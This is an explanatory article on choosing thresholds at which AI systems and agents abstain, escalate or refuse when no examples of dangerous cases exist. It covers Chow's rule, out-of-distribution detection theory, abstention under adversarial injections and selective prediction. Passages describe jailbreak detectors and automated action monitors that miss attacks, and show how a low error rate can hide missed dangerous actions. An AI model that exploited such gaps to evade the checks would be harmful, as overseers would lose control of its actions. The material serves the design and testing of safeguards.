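# Setting an AI system's threshold for deferring when no examples of the dangerous cases are available

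## Background: scores, thresholds and the two errors

A deferral system is a model or agent with a rule for when it should not act alone. The rule gives each input or proposed action a number, called its score. When the score exceeds a threshold, the system withholds its answer, asks a person or declines. Operators have to choose the threshold before deployment, when they usually have many ordinary inputs on record but no examples of the dangerous inputs the rule is meant to catch, called the unseen cases.

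Deferral can mean abstention, escalation or refusal, which differ mostly in who has to act next. A model abstains by replying that it does not know, and the user must look elsewhere for an answer. Escalation passes the decision to a person, who approves, corrects or takes over. Refusal means turning down a request because fulfilling it would do harm, and the requester must then rephrase, give up or try another system. Some writers use these terms differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the language-model literature, uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer, whether because the question has no answer, the model lacks confidence or the reply would conflict with human values.

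The harm from a wrong deferral also varies. A needless abstention deprives the user of a correct answer. A needless refusal turns away someone with a legitimate request, and often nobody notices the mistake. Needless escalation takes up a reviewer's time and, with enough repetition, wears down their attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this "approval fatigue" among users of the company's coding agent, who had to approve each command and over time stopped looking closely at what they were approving. To address this, an automated check now reviews each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The agent looks for another route after a block, so a wrong block causes a detour, and a person may never see it.

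### Where the problem comes from

The mathematics goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gave an optimum rule for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of labelling it. Chow's rule deals with inputs that are hard to classify among known classes. Inputs from outside those classes became a separate subject in 2013, when *Toward Open Set Recognition*, by Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, formalised the case in which some classes appear only in testing. In the paper's example, a classifier has learned to separate dogs from frogs and birds with a plane. It labels everything on the dog side of the plane as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so it mislabels a raccoon as a dog.

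Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, brought the question to deep learning. Their score was the network's confidence, the largest of the probabilities that its final "softmax" step assigns to the classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection". An OOD input is drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, observe that these two fields have since developed largely in parallel, with OOD researchers testing on images from other datasets and open-set researchers testing on images from other categories.

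Neither field is about danger as such, and it is easy to slide from one notion to another. An input can be unfamiliar, the system's output can be wrong, and acting on it can be dangerous, each without the others:

- *Unfamiliar only.* Hendrycks and Gimpel gave product reviews to a classifier trained on film reviews. The inputs were OOD, but a glowing review of a toaster is still a positive review, and a classifier that labels it so is right and does no harm.
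- *Wrong only.* Their image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, mislabelled 4.96% of test images from the very dataset it had trained on. Calling a familiar sort of cat a dog hurts nobody.
- *Dangerous only.* Someone asks in plain English how to get into a former partner's email account, and the model gives accurate steps. The wording is ordinary and the answer is correct.

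A score built to detect one of these can miss the others. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open-set methods, warns that "uncertain is not unknown", and that a system may not be uncertain about unknown inputs. The third example is even harder to detect, because neither low confidence nor unfamiliarity reveals it. Wen and colleagues therefore use separate functions for whether a query is answerable, how confident the model is, and whether the query and response accord with human values, and leave the designer to combine them.

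### The two errors in numbers

Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions a day for a company, editing files, sending messages and querying a database. Each action gets a score, and a higher score means more reason to defer. The operator reserves a log of 999 ordinary actions, the calibration set, for choosing the threshold. Perhaps one action in 10,000 is dangerous, but the log contains none. The operator is willing to have people review 1% of ordinary actions.

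A threshold can produce two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary actions that the system defers. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and the detection rate is the share that it stops. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but can only add misses.

To meet the 1% budget, the operator sorts the 999 scores and sets the threshold at the tenth highest. If a new ordinary action resembles the logged ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top ten, which has a 1% chance of happening and produces about 100 reviews a day. A later section covers conformal methods, which turn this reasoning into a formal test.

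The budget alone determines that workload. A random-number generator used as the score would also send about 100 actions a day to the reviewers, and would catch one in every hundred dangerous actions. A perfect score would catch them all, but the reviewers would still find only about one dangerous action a day among the 101 they review. The operator cannot tell from the log which of these situations applies, as the next section proves.

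Researchers often summarise a score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection rate against false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a random dangerous input scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect ranking. It is a poor guide to performance at any particular threshold. Suppose 5% of ordinary actions score above every dangerous action and the other 95% score below. The AUROC is 95%, but a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate falls within that top 5%, so the system catches no dangerous actions. Now suppose another score puts half the dangerous actions above everything else and scatters the other half among the ordinary ones. Its AUROC is only 75%, but it catches just over half the dangerous actions at the same false-alarm rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim,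 Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found real cases of the first kind among detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Some detectors had a high AUROC but caught few attacks from particular families at low false-alarm rates.

"False positive" has opposite meanings in neighbouring fields. In OOD detection, the ordinary inputs are commonly the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts as ordinary. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports cutting the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3% at a true positive rate of 95%. This means that the detector accepts 4.3% of OOD images as ordinary when it accepts 95% of the ordinary ones. This measure, often written FPR95, is a miss rate. In jailbreak detection, the attack is the positive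 class, so a false positive is a harmless prompt that the detector flags.

| Quantity | OOD detection, ordinary inputs positive | Jailbreak detection, attacks positive |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1 − true positive rate | false positive rate |
| Detection rate | 1 − false positive rate | true positive rate |
| Miss rate | false positive rate | 1 − true positive rate |

The operating points differ as well. Accepting 95% of ordinary inputs means a 5% false-alarm rate, which would be 500 reviews a day for the example agent. Only AUROC is unaffected by the change of convention. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it the same.

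### Chow's rule

A budget says what the operator will spend. Whether the spending is sensible depends on what mistakes cost. Let a mistake cost c_w and a deferral c_l, with c_w the larger, and let p be the probability that the system's answer or action is right. A right action costs nothing, so acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while deferring costs c_l whatever happens. Deferring is cheaper when

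(1 − p) × c_w > c_l, which is the same as p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

This is Chow's rule in the notation of *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), which applies it to language-model agents. If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. If a dangerous action costs as much as 10,000 reviews, the cut-off is 99.99%. At the assumed rate of one dangerous action in 10,000, an operator who knows nothing else about a particular action is exactly at the break-even point.

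By the same arithmetic, the example's budget of 100 reviews a day is worthwhile only if the detection rate times c_w exceeds about 100 × c_l. At a detection rate of 50%, c_w would have to be more than about 200 times c_l. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake that reaches them. If tired reviewers approve half of those mistakes, deferring prevents only half the damage, and the cut-off in the four-to-one case falls from 75% to 50%.

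Often nobody can state the costs. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that errors and rejections may not be measured in the same units. One can instead cap the error rate among the answers given, or require a minimum share of answers. They prove that the best strategy in either case is still to compute the expected loss on each input and defer when it exceeds a threshold, with only the threshold's value changing.

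*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes giving language models the rule as an exam instruction. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 9 points at t = 0.9. "I don't know" therefore scores 1 point less than a correct answer (c_l) and a mistake scores 1/(1 − t) points less (c_w), so 1 − c_l/c_w equals t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first successful training of a single model to adjust its abstentions to whatever confidence target the user writes in the prompt.

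### The probability that the rule needs

The rule depends on an estimate of p, but that estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the cut-off for the decision to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% cut-off, where telling 88% from 96% doesn't change the decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in the estimate moves the effective cut-off by the same amount. With a cut-off of 75%, an agent that overestimates p by 15 points will act whenever the true p exceeds 60%, and near that level the expected loss from acting is about 1.6 times the loss from a review.

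Biases of that size are common. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often the models escalated, and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but only because errors between −38 and +27 points cancelled out. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. On the hardest version of a task that involved guessing a person's age at death, stated confidence averaged 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. The models tended to be underconfident on easy questions, so no single correction would work for both easy and hard ones.

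An operator with labelled examples can measure such errors and adjust. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which isn't possible for a class without examples. Training a model on mathematics with *CALIBER* (2026), a method for improving stated confidence, reduced calibration error on two general question sets, though visible gaps remained.

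With unseen cases even perfect calibration on ordinary data is not enough. Let q be the probability that the system's answer is right provided the input belongs to a known class, and let u be the probability that the input belongs to an unseen one. An answer chosen from the known classes is always wrong for an unseen class, so

p = q × (1 − u).

Suppose a classifier's only classes are "cat" and "dog", and a blurred photograph has a 90% chance of showing an aeroplane, 9.9% a cat and 0.1% a dog. If the aeroplane is ruled out, the probability of "cat" is 99%, so a classifier that reports 99% is perfectly calibrated for images that all show cats or dogs. But "cat" has only a 9.9% chance of being right for this photograph. Chow's rule with a 75% cut-off would accept the answer because the reported confidence is 99%, although it should defer because the real chance is below 75%.

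*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the form of the best rule. The rule adds Chow's term, 1 − q, to a second term that measures how common such an input is among outliers relative to how common it is among ordinary inputs. If outliers carry no penalty, the second term vanishes and Chow's rule remains. If they do carry a penalty, the paper proves that any fixed confidence threshold will disagree with the best possible decision in some situations, because confidence among the known classes gives no information about the unknown class.

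Results in practice are sometimes better than the worst case. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its confidence averaged 91%, well above a 75% cut-off. Real digits tended to score higher still, and confidence separated them from noise with an AUROC of 90%. The ranking was useful even though the probability was not, which is a good reason to set a threshold by its rank among ordinary scores, as the example's operator does, rather than by Chow's formula. This controls the number of reviews but does not supply u. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, note that without OOD data even the overall share of OOD inputs is unknowable. The example's figure of one dangerous action in 10,000 is likewise an assumption, and the operator cannot check it against the log of 999 ordinary actions.

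## What ordinary examples can and cannot settle

The share of dangerous actions is not the only thing missing from the operator's log. The log also contains no information about how many of those actions the threshold will stop. The argument for this has three premises:

1. *Ordinary data fix the false-alarm rate.* The operator relied on this to meet the 1% budget.
2. *The miss rate depends on the scores of the unseen cases.*
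3. *Many distributions of unseen cases fit the same ordinary data.* The log holds only ordinary actions, so every entry would be the same if the dangerous actions looked completely different.

It follows that nobody can estimate the miss rate from ordinary data without a further assumption about the unseen cases.

Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the operator sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of them exceed. If the scores of unseen dangerous actions have the same spread but centre on 4, the threshold is 1.67 below their average, and the system catches about 95% of them. If they instead centre on 0, like the ordinary scores, the system catches about 1%. The calibration data, the threshold and the reviewers' workload from ordinary actions are identical in both cases.

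A better statistical method would not help, because the data are the same in both worlds. An estimate of 48% is wrong by 47 percentage points either way, and any other estimate is further off in one of the worlds. Unlike ordinary sampling error, this uncertainty does not shrink with a bigger log. A million logged actions would determine the threshold very precisely, but the detection rate could still be anywhere between 0% and 100%. The only lower limit that holds in every possible world is zero, since in some worlds every dangerous action scores below the threshold.

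Dangerous actions may usually look odd, but that is a further assumption of the kind the argument requires. If the operator assumes that the scores of unseen dangerous actions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of at least 3, the detection rate is at least 75%. That figure depends on the assumption, which the operator cannot confirm from the log.

### Can any detector be guaranteed to work?

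The example takes the score as given. An operator might hope to do better by designing a score that puts anything unfamiliar at the top. Fang and colleagues study when an algorithm trained only on ordinary data can produce a good detector. They call OOD detection "learnable" over a set of possible situations if some algorithm A satisfies

E[R_D(A(S)) − inf R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n) for every situation D in the set,

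where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. Here S is a sample of n ordinary examples and A(S) is the detector that the algorithm produces from it. A situation D consists of an ordinary distribution, an OOD distribution and the proportions in which they mix. R_D is the average loss on that mixture, and the infimum is the lowest loss that any detector h in a chosen class could achieve. So the algorithm has to approach the best available detector in every situation, without being told which one it is in. A second definition replaces the loss with AUROC, to cover ranking without a threshold.

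If the set includes every possible situation, OOD detection is not learnable under either definition, except for trivial classes of detectors. This is because both distributions can produce some of the same inputs. Suppose the instruction "delete the old backups" sometimes comes from an administrator and sometimes from an intruder. The best way to treat it depends on how often each of them sends it, which cannot be learned from ordinary data. AUROC does not depend on these proportions, but overlap is a problem there too. If every OOD input is a copy of one ordinary message, the best ranking puts that message first for deferral, but the training data are the same whichever message is copied.

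Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection can remain unlearnable even when the two distributions have disjoint supports (roughly, when no input could come from both). Their theorem involves the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of a class of classifiers by the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough to make ordinary classification learnable, but it is an obstacle to OOD detection with disjoint supports if the class can flag any given point as OOD and can accept unlimited numbers of points. Neural networks usually meet these conditions. A similar theorem for AUROC shows that the difficulty goes beyond placing the threshold, because no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal ranking either.

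Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, remove the restriction on the class of detectors and still find that disjoint supports are not enough. In their counterexample, all inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. In one situation, ordinary inputs are spread evenly over the whole interval. In the others, the interval has a tiny gap that contains no ordinary inputs, and every OOD input is the same point inside that gap. A finite sample will almost certainly contain no points from a sufficiently small region, whether or not that region is a gap, so a detector learned from the sample cannot depend on where the gap is.

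A short calculation gives a lower bound on the detector's error rate. Let π be the share of OOD inputs at test time, and let r be the detector's highest average error rate across these situations. If the detector accepts some point with probability p, its error rate is at least πp when the OOD inputs are at that point. So p is at most r/π at every point in the interval. When there is no gap, the detector therefore accepts at most a share r/π of the ordinary inputs, and its error rate is at least (1 − π)(1 − r/π). Since r is at least this large, rearranging gives r ≥ π(1 − π).

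One in 10,000 of the example agent's actions is dangerous, so a system that never defers has an error rate of 0.01%. The lower bound is 99.99% of that, so no detector can guarantee a meaningful improvement on never deferring. This calculation counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If half of all inputs are OOD, the bound is 25%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

### Assumptions that restore learnability

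Garov and Chaudhuri then ask what else one would have to assume. They distinguish two kinds of successful learning. In uniform learning, a number of ordinary examples fixed in advance is enough, whatever the distribution. In non-uniform learning, the learner eventually stops with a good detector, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the distribution and has no limit set in advance.

| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
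|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | Impossible | Impossible |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Possible | Possible if the ordinary support has a known maximum size |
| Disjoint supports, and one of the two distributions has a density that is smooth to a known degree | Possible | Possible if the ordinary support has a known maximum size |
| Disjoint supports, and the ordinary support is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
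| Disjoint supports, and the ordinary support is convex and its distribution has a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum size |

Smoothness helps because a smooth density can only fall to zero gradually. If the OOD density is zero at every ordinary input, it must also be small nearby, so OOD inputs cannot concentrate in a tiny gap. Convexity means the ordinary support contains every point on the line between any two of its points, so the learner can fill in the space between its examples. This approach fails if nearly all ordinary inputs lie on the edge of a disc, because the shape formed by joining any finite number of them misses nearly all of the edge. Requiring the ordinary inputs to have a density rules out this case.

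The possible cases rest on variations of a single idea, which the paper calls the "Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure":

1. Collect a sample of ordinary inputs.
2. Consider every situation that the assumptions allow and that could have produced this sample.
3. Mark every point where OOD inputs could occur in any of those situations.
4. Accept only the points that remain, and defer on everything else.

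This detector never accepts an OOD input if its assumptions hold. When the supports are more than τ apart, a simple version accepts any input within distance τ of an example in the sample. An agent using this rule would act alone only if its proposed action was within distance τ of one in the log.

Operators usually set a threshold to fit a review budget. Here the score is the distance to the nearest logged action, and the threshold is τ, which comes from an assumption about danger. The miss rate is then zero by assumption, and the operator can measure the false-alarm rate on held-out ordinary data. If that rate is too high, the operator can collect more ordinary examples. Raising the threshold above τ would also reduce reviews, but the miss rate would no longer be guaranteed to be zero.

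Collecting enough examples may be impractical. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof for supports of bounded size divides the space into small cubes and requires enough examples to reach every cube that matters. If the ordinary support is ten times as wide as τ, their upper limit on the number of cubes is 800 in two dimensions and about 10^18 in ten, and the proof requires even more examples than that. Far fewer may be enough if real data occupy a small part of the space, but that would be another assumption.

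Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that some such restriction is unavoidable. It applies when the possible situations include arbitrarily large sets of points in which any point could be either ordinary or OOD, and when probability can move freely among the points of each support. Suppose the learner gets N ordinary examples from a set of 3N points, of which 2N, chosen at random, are ordinary and the other N are OOD. The sample misses at least N ordinary points, which the learner cannot tell apart from the N OOD points. If it defers on everything outside the sample, it defers on at least half of the ordinary inputs, and if it accepts everything, it misses every OOD input. No learner can therefore guarantee an error rate below the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2. For the example agent that bound is π, the error rate of a system that never defers.

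### Benchmarks and dangerous requests

Detectors can do well on benchmarks despite these theorems, because a benchmark uses a particular set of OOD inputs, which often provides the separation that the theorems require. The detector by Liang and colleagues, for instance, accepted only 4.3% of OOD images in one test. A common test uses CIFAR-10's colour photographs as the ordinary inputs and handwritten digits as the OOD ones. Fang and colleagues call such cases "far-OOD" and show that they are learnable under suitable conditions, including by a detector based on distance to the nearest training examples. A harder test pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs with different classes. Fang and colleagues note that the two distributions in such "near-OOD" tests may overlap, and that detection may then not be learnable. They leave open when near-OOD detection is feasible.

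Garov and Chaudhuri suggest another reason for the good results. The theorems concern the worst case, in which an opponent may choose the situation hardest for the detector, but nobody chooses benchmark images that way. They present both explanations as plausible and acknowledge that their positive results do not explain why detectors succeed across the full range of benchmarks.

Dangerous requests often lack both advantages. A phone's owner and a thief can both type "How do I unlock this phone without the passcode?" A score that depends only on the text is the same for both, so the system either defers on both or answers both. Small differences in wording help little. A request for help getting into "my late father's email account" may be legitimate, while one about "my ex-husband's email account" probably is not. A rule that accepts anything within a distance τ of a logged request would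 need a τ smaller than the distance between these two requests. It would then accept little except near-copies of logged requests and would defer on most new legitimate ones. Attackers also have a reason to make their requests resemble ordinary ones, which can make the distance between dangerous and legitimate requests even smaller.

Fang and colleagues prove that suitable neural networks can learn detection with disjoint supports if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text meets this condition when its length is capped, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows 10^80 sequences of 20 words. The no-free-lunch argument applies to any log with fewer than a third as many entries as there are possible texts, which includes any log that could be collected in practice.

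More information about the situation can sometimes help a score separate dangerous cases from ordinary ones. The command to delete a table may be routine in a test database and disastrous in the one that serves customers. Because the command is the same in both cases, a score can distinguish them only if it also uses other information, such as the database's name. This works less well for the locked phone, because the system may have no reliable information about who is asking.

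### What unlabelled test inputs add

The impossibility results assume that the learner has only ordinary data. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) also give it a batch of unlabelled inputs from the setting where it will be used. They call this "PQ learning", after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. Q can be any distribution, but the same fixed function must determine the correct labels in training and testing, and that function must belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension d.

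The setting covers the problem of unseen dangers directly. Let the function label each action as safe or dangerous. Every training label is then "safe", a case that Goldwasser and colleagues mention as useful for detecting anomalies such as illegal images. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples. Here h may simply label everything safe.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
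3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs.

The search always includes the true labelling function, since that function matches h on the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining test inputs, the true function would differ from h on all of those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it will rarely reject new inputs from the same distribution.

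With n labelled examples and n unlabelled ones, the result holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The system makes mistakes on at most 2ε* of test inputs and rejects at most ε* of ordinary ones, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For a class with d = 10, a million examples of each kind and δ = 1%, ε* is about 3.4%, so the guarantee allows errors on 6.8% of test inputs. This is a serious weakness when danger is rare. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a system can miss every dangerous action with an error rate of only 0.01%, well within the guarantee. The algorithm allows fewer errors in exchange for more rejections, but it still works by finding suspicious groups of inputs, and a few isolated dangerous inputs may not form one.

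Rejectron is better suited to repeated attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a version of their result for an adversary who knows the classifier and replaces any number of test inputs. In an experiment on handwritten letters, they found images that a classifier mislabelled, repeated them many times in the test set, and ran a variant of the algorithm. The variant achieved high accuracy and rejected mostly the adversarial images, whereas a method that ignores the test batch cannot detect the repetition. The system must wait for the batch before deciding, which an agent often cannot do, although a daily check could still find harmful actions after the fact.

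The guarantee on rejections covers only inputs from the training distribution. If legitimate users start sending new kinds of request, the system may reject all of them. The result also depends on clean labels and a class that contains the correct classifier. If even the best classifier in the class makes errors at a rate η, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. Ignoring constant factors, that is 10% when η is 1%.

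Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, get a stronger result by giving each abstention a fixed price. Let a mistake cost 1 and an abstention cost c. Their method considers every labelling function in the class that fits the training data, and chooses abstentions to minimise the loss under the worst of these functions. Its expected loss per test input is at most

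c × TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The first term is roughly the loss from abstaining on the part of Q that P does not cover, and the second is the usual error from learning from a finite sample. With d = 10 and a million examples of each kind, the second term is about 0.04%, which is four times the loss from missing every dangerous action in the example. Bringing the bound below that loss takes about five million examples of each kind, even if the penalty for abstaining is almost zero.

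Both results rely on the known class of labelling functions. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard certification is without such a class. The operator wants a certificate that the error rate among the answers given is below a set limit and that the share of inputs answered is above a set minimum. Without the minimum, a system could meet the error limit by deferring on nearly everything. The paper assumes that no input is more than a fixed number of times as common in deployment as in training, which already excludes completely new kinds of input. Even so, it proves that if the operator does not know how much each input's frequency has changed, no procedure works for all changes within that bound, however much data is available.

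Certification becomes possible if the operator can divide inputs in advance into groups within which the change is uniform, but it may still be rare. In 1,024 simulated conditions, the practical version of the method issued a certificate in 8, compared with 583 for a version given the exact change. Neither version issued a false certificate. The method certified nothing for a question-answering system that moved from Wikipedia passages to news articles.

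### What free abstention adds

An agent usually has to decide on each action as it comes. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies this setting with an adversary who can insert inputs into the stream. In each of T rounds, the learner receives either an ordinary input or an injected one, without knowing which. It predicts a label or abstains, then sees the correct label, which always comes from a fixed function in a known class with VC dimension d. The learner's total error counts all wrong predictions and any abstentions on ordinary inputs, but not abstentions on injected inputs.

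If the learner cannot abstain, the adversary can force an unlimited number of mistakes even in very simple cases. Suppose the label is 1 for every number above some unknown cut-off and 0 below it. The adversary can keep sending numbers from the region where the label is still uncertain. A learner that may abstain can decline to answer when it is uncertain and would learn little from a mistake. Goel and colleagues show that if this learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, its total error is at most of the order of d² log T, however many inputs the adversary injects.

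Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve this to d log T. Their learner keeps a numerical measure of how much uncertainty remains about the labelling function. For each input, it calculates what the measure would be after each of the two possible labels. If both values are still high, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so that a mistake removes a lot of it. The measure starts at (1 + β)^d or less, where β is a number that the operator chooses. Each mistake reduces the measure by at least a quarter, and it never falls below 1. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

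d × log(1 + β) / log(4/3),

and the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most 2T/β. For 10,000 actions, d = 10 and β = 10,000, this gives at most 320 mistakes and an average of no more than two needless abstentions.

Knowing the ordinary distribution matters a great deal. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that a learner without this knowledge can have a total error of at least order √T, even for a class with VC dimension 1. The proof again uses different worlds that produce the same data. It divides the stream into about √T blocks, each with its own distribution of inputs. One block, picked at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the adversary injects all the others. The stream looks the same whichever block is ordinary, so each abstention has about a 1 in √T chance of being needless. Each prediction has a similar chance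 of being wrong, up to a constant factor, until the learner discovers the rare positive label in the ordinary block. Over T rounds, these risks add up to about √T errors.

Blanchard and colleagues show how a learner in this position can trade one kind of error for the other. For any a from 0 up to but not including 1, it can limit its mistakes to the order of T^a and its needless abstentions to the order of d × T^(1−a), and no learner can do better across all classes of that dimension. These results hold if the adversary plans all the injections in advance. If the adversary can react to the learner's decisions, the paper's bounds cover fewer classes and are much weaker. For linear classifiers with p features, the bounds contain a term of the order of p⁵, and p⁵ is already 100,000 with ten features.

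These guarantees suit problems in which individual mistakes do little harm. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which branch of a program will run next and starts work on it early. A wrong prediction wastes some time, and the processor soon detects it. A limit of 320 mistakes offers little protection when an agent can delete a company's records, because its first mistake could cause serious damage.

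Abstention also creates work for the agent's operator. If an attacker injected thousands of suspicious inputs and the learner abstained on all of them, its error would not increase, but people would have to review the inputs. The agent's feedback also differs from what the theory assumes. Goel and colleagues assume that the learner finds out the correct label after every round, and Blanchard and colleagues also cover the case in which it finds out only in rounds where it makes a prediction. When a system escalates to people, the reviewers supply the correct answer for the cases it defers, while mistakes among the actions it takes alone may go unnoticed. A later section covers guarantees for agents that can ask a mentor.

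## Selective prediction: controlling errors among the answers given

If a person goes through a log of ordinary actions and marks which ones were right, the operator can use those labels to control how often the system is wrong when it acts alone. Researchers call this selective prediction. The operator still cannot bound the miss rate from such a log.

Two quantities describe such a system. The answer rate is the share of inputs that it handles without deferring, which the literature calls coverage. The selective risk is the error rate among those inputs:

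selective risk = P(answered and wrong) / P(answered).

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. The operator makes it defer on the 200 questions with the highest scores, which include 80 of the 100 it gets wrong. The answer rate is now 80%, and the selective risk has fallen from 10% to 20/800, or 2.5%. Deferring on 200 questions at random would have removed only about 20 of the errors and left the selective risk at about 10%.

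A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against answer rate for every threshold. At a 100% answer rate, selective risk equals the model's overall error rate. If the score is good, the curve drops quickly as the system starts to defer. Changing the threshold only moves the system along the curve, and lowering the curve itself takes a better score or a better model. The area under the curve is a common summary but, like AUROC, it doesn't determine which threshold to use. Drawing the curve requires labelled test data, so a threshold read off it is chosen after seeing the correct answers.

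### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a procedure for choosing the threshold in advance. The operator supplies a trained classifier, a score, m labelled examples, a target risk r*, and the probability δ with which the guarantee may fail. The procedure is a binary search:

1. Sort the examples by score and try a threshold in the middle.
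2. Count the n examples that the system would answer and the k answers that are wrong.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true selective risk.
4. If b is below r*, move the threshold to answer more. Otherwise, move it to answer less. Repeat for ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, halving the range each time.

The bound b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ/⌈log₂ m⌉, summing over j from 0 to k.

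The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than b, so few errors would be too unlikely to believe. The search tests several thresholds, and each could look good by luck, so the procedure divides δ by the number of search steps.

If there are no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ/⌈log₂ m⌉. The example operator has a log of 999 actions and accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. The search takes ten steps, so the right side is 0.005, and guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% requires at least 528 answered actions with no errors. Guaranteeing at most 0.01%, the assumed rate of dangerous actions, would require about 58,000.

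Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right 93.5% of the time. With a target of 1%, a δ of 0.1% and about 5,000 calibration images, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The paper reports a bound of 0.99%, which looks too low. At the chosen threshold, the system made about 31 errors on the 3,911 calibration images it answered, and the equation gives a bound of about 1.5% for those counts. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the method to identifying molecules from their mass spectra. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bounds the same error rate with conformal methods, which the next section covers.

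The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the score. With a poor score, the system answers fewer inputs, and with a very poor one, the target may be impossible to meet. But the guarantee requires the calibration examples and the future inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution, so it no longer applies if a new kind of danger appears after calibration. If dangerous inputs were always part of the distribution but were too rare to appear in the sample, the guarantee remains true but gives almost no protection against them.

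### How a low error rate can hide misses

The reason is that selective risk is an average. Let π be the share of unseen cases among all inputs. Let a_o and a_u be the answer rates on ordinary inputs and unseen cases, and r_o and r_u the error rates among those answers. Then

selective risk = [(1 − π) × a_o × r_o + π × a_u × r_u] / [(1 − π) × a_o + π × a_u].

Suppose a system answers 90% of ordinary inputs with a 2% error rate. One input in 100 is an unseen case, and the system answers 80% of these, always wrongly. Of 10,000 inputs, it answers 8,910 ordinary ones, about 178 of them wrongly, and 80 unseen cases, all wrongly. That makes 258 errors in 8,990 answers, a selective risk of about 2.9%. An operator with a limit of 3% would approve this system, although its miss rate on unseen cases is 80%.

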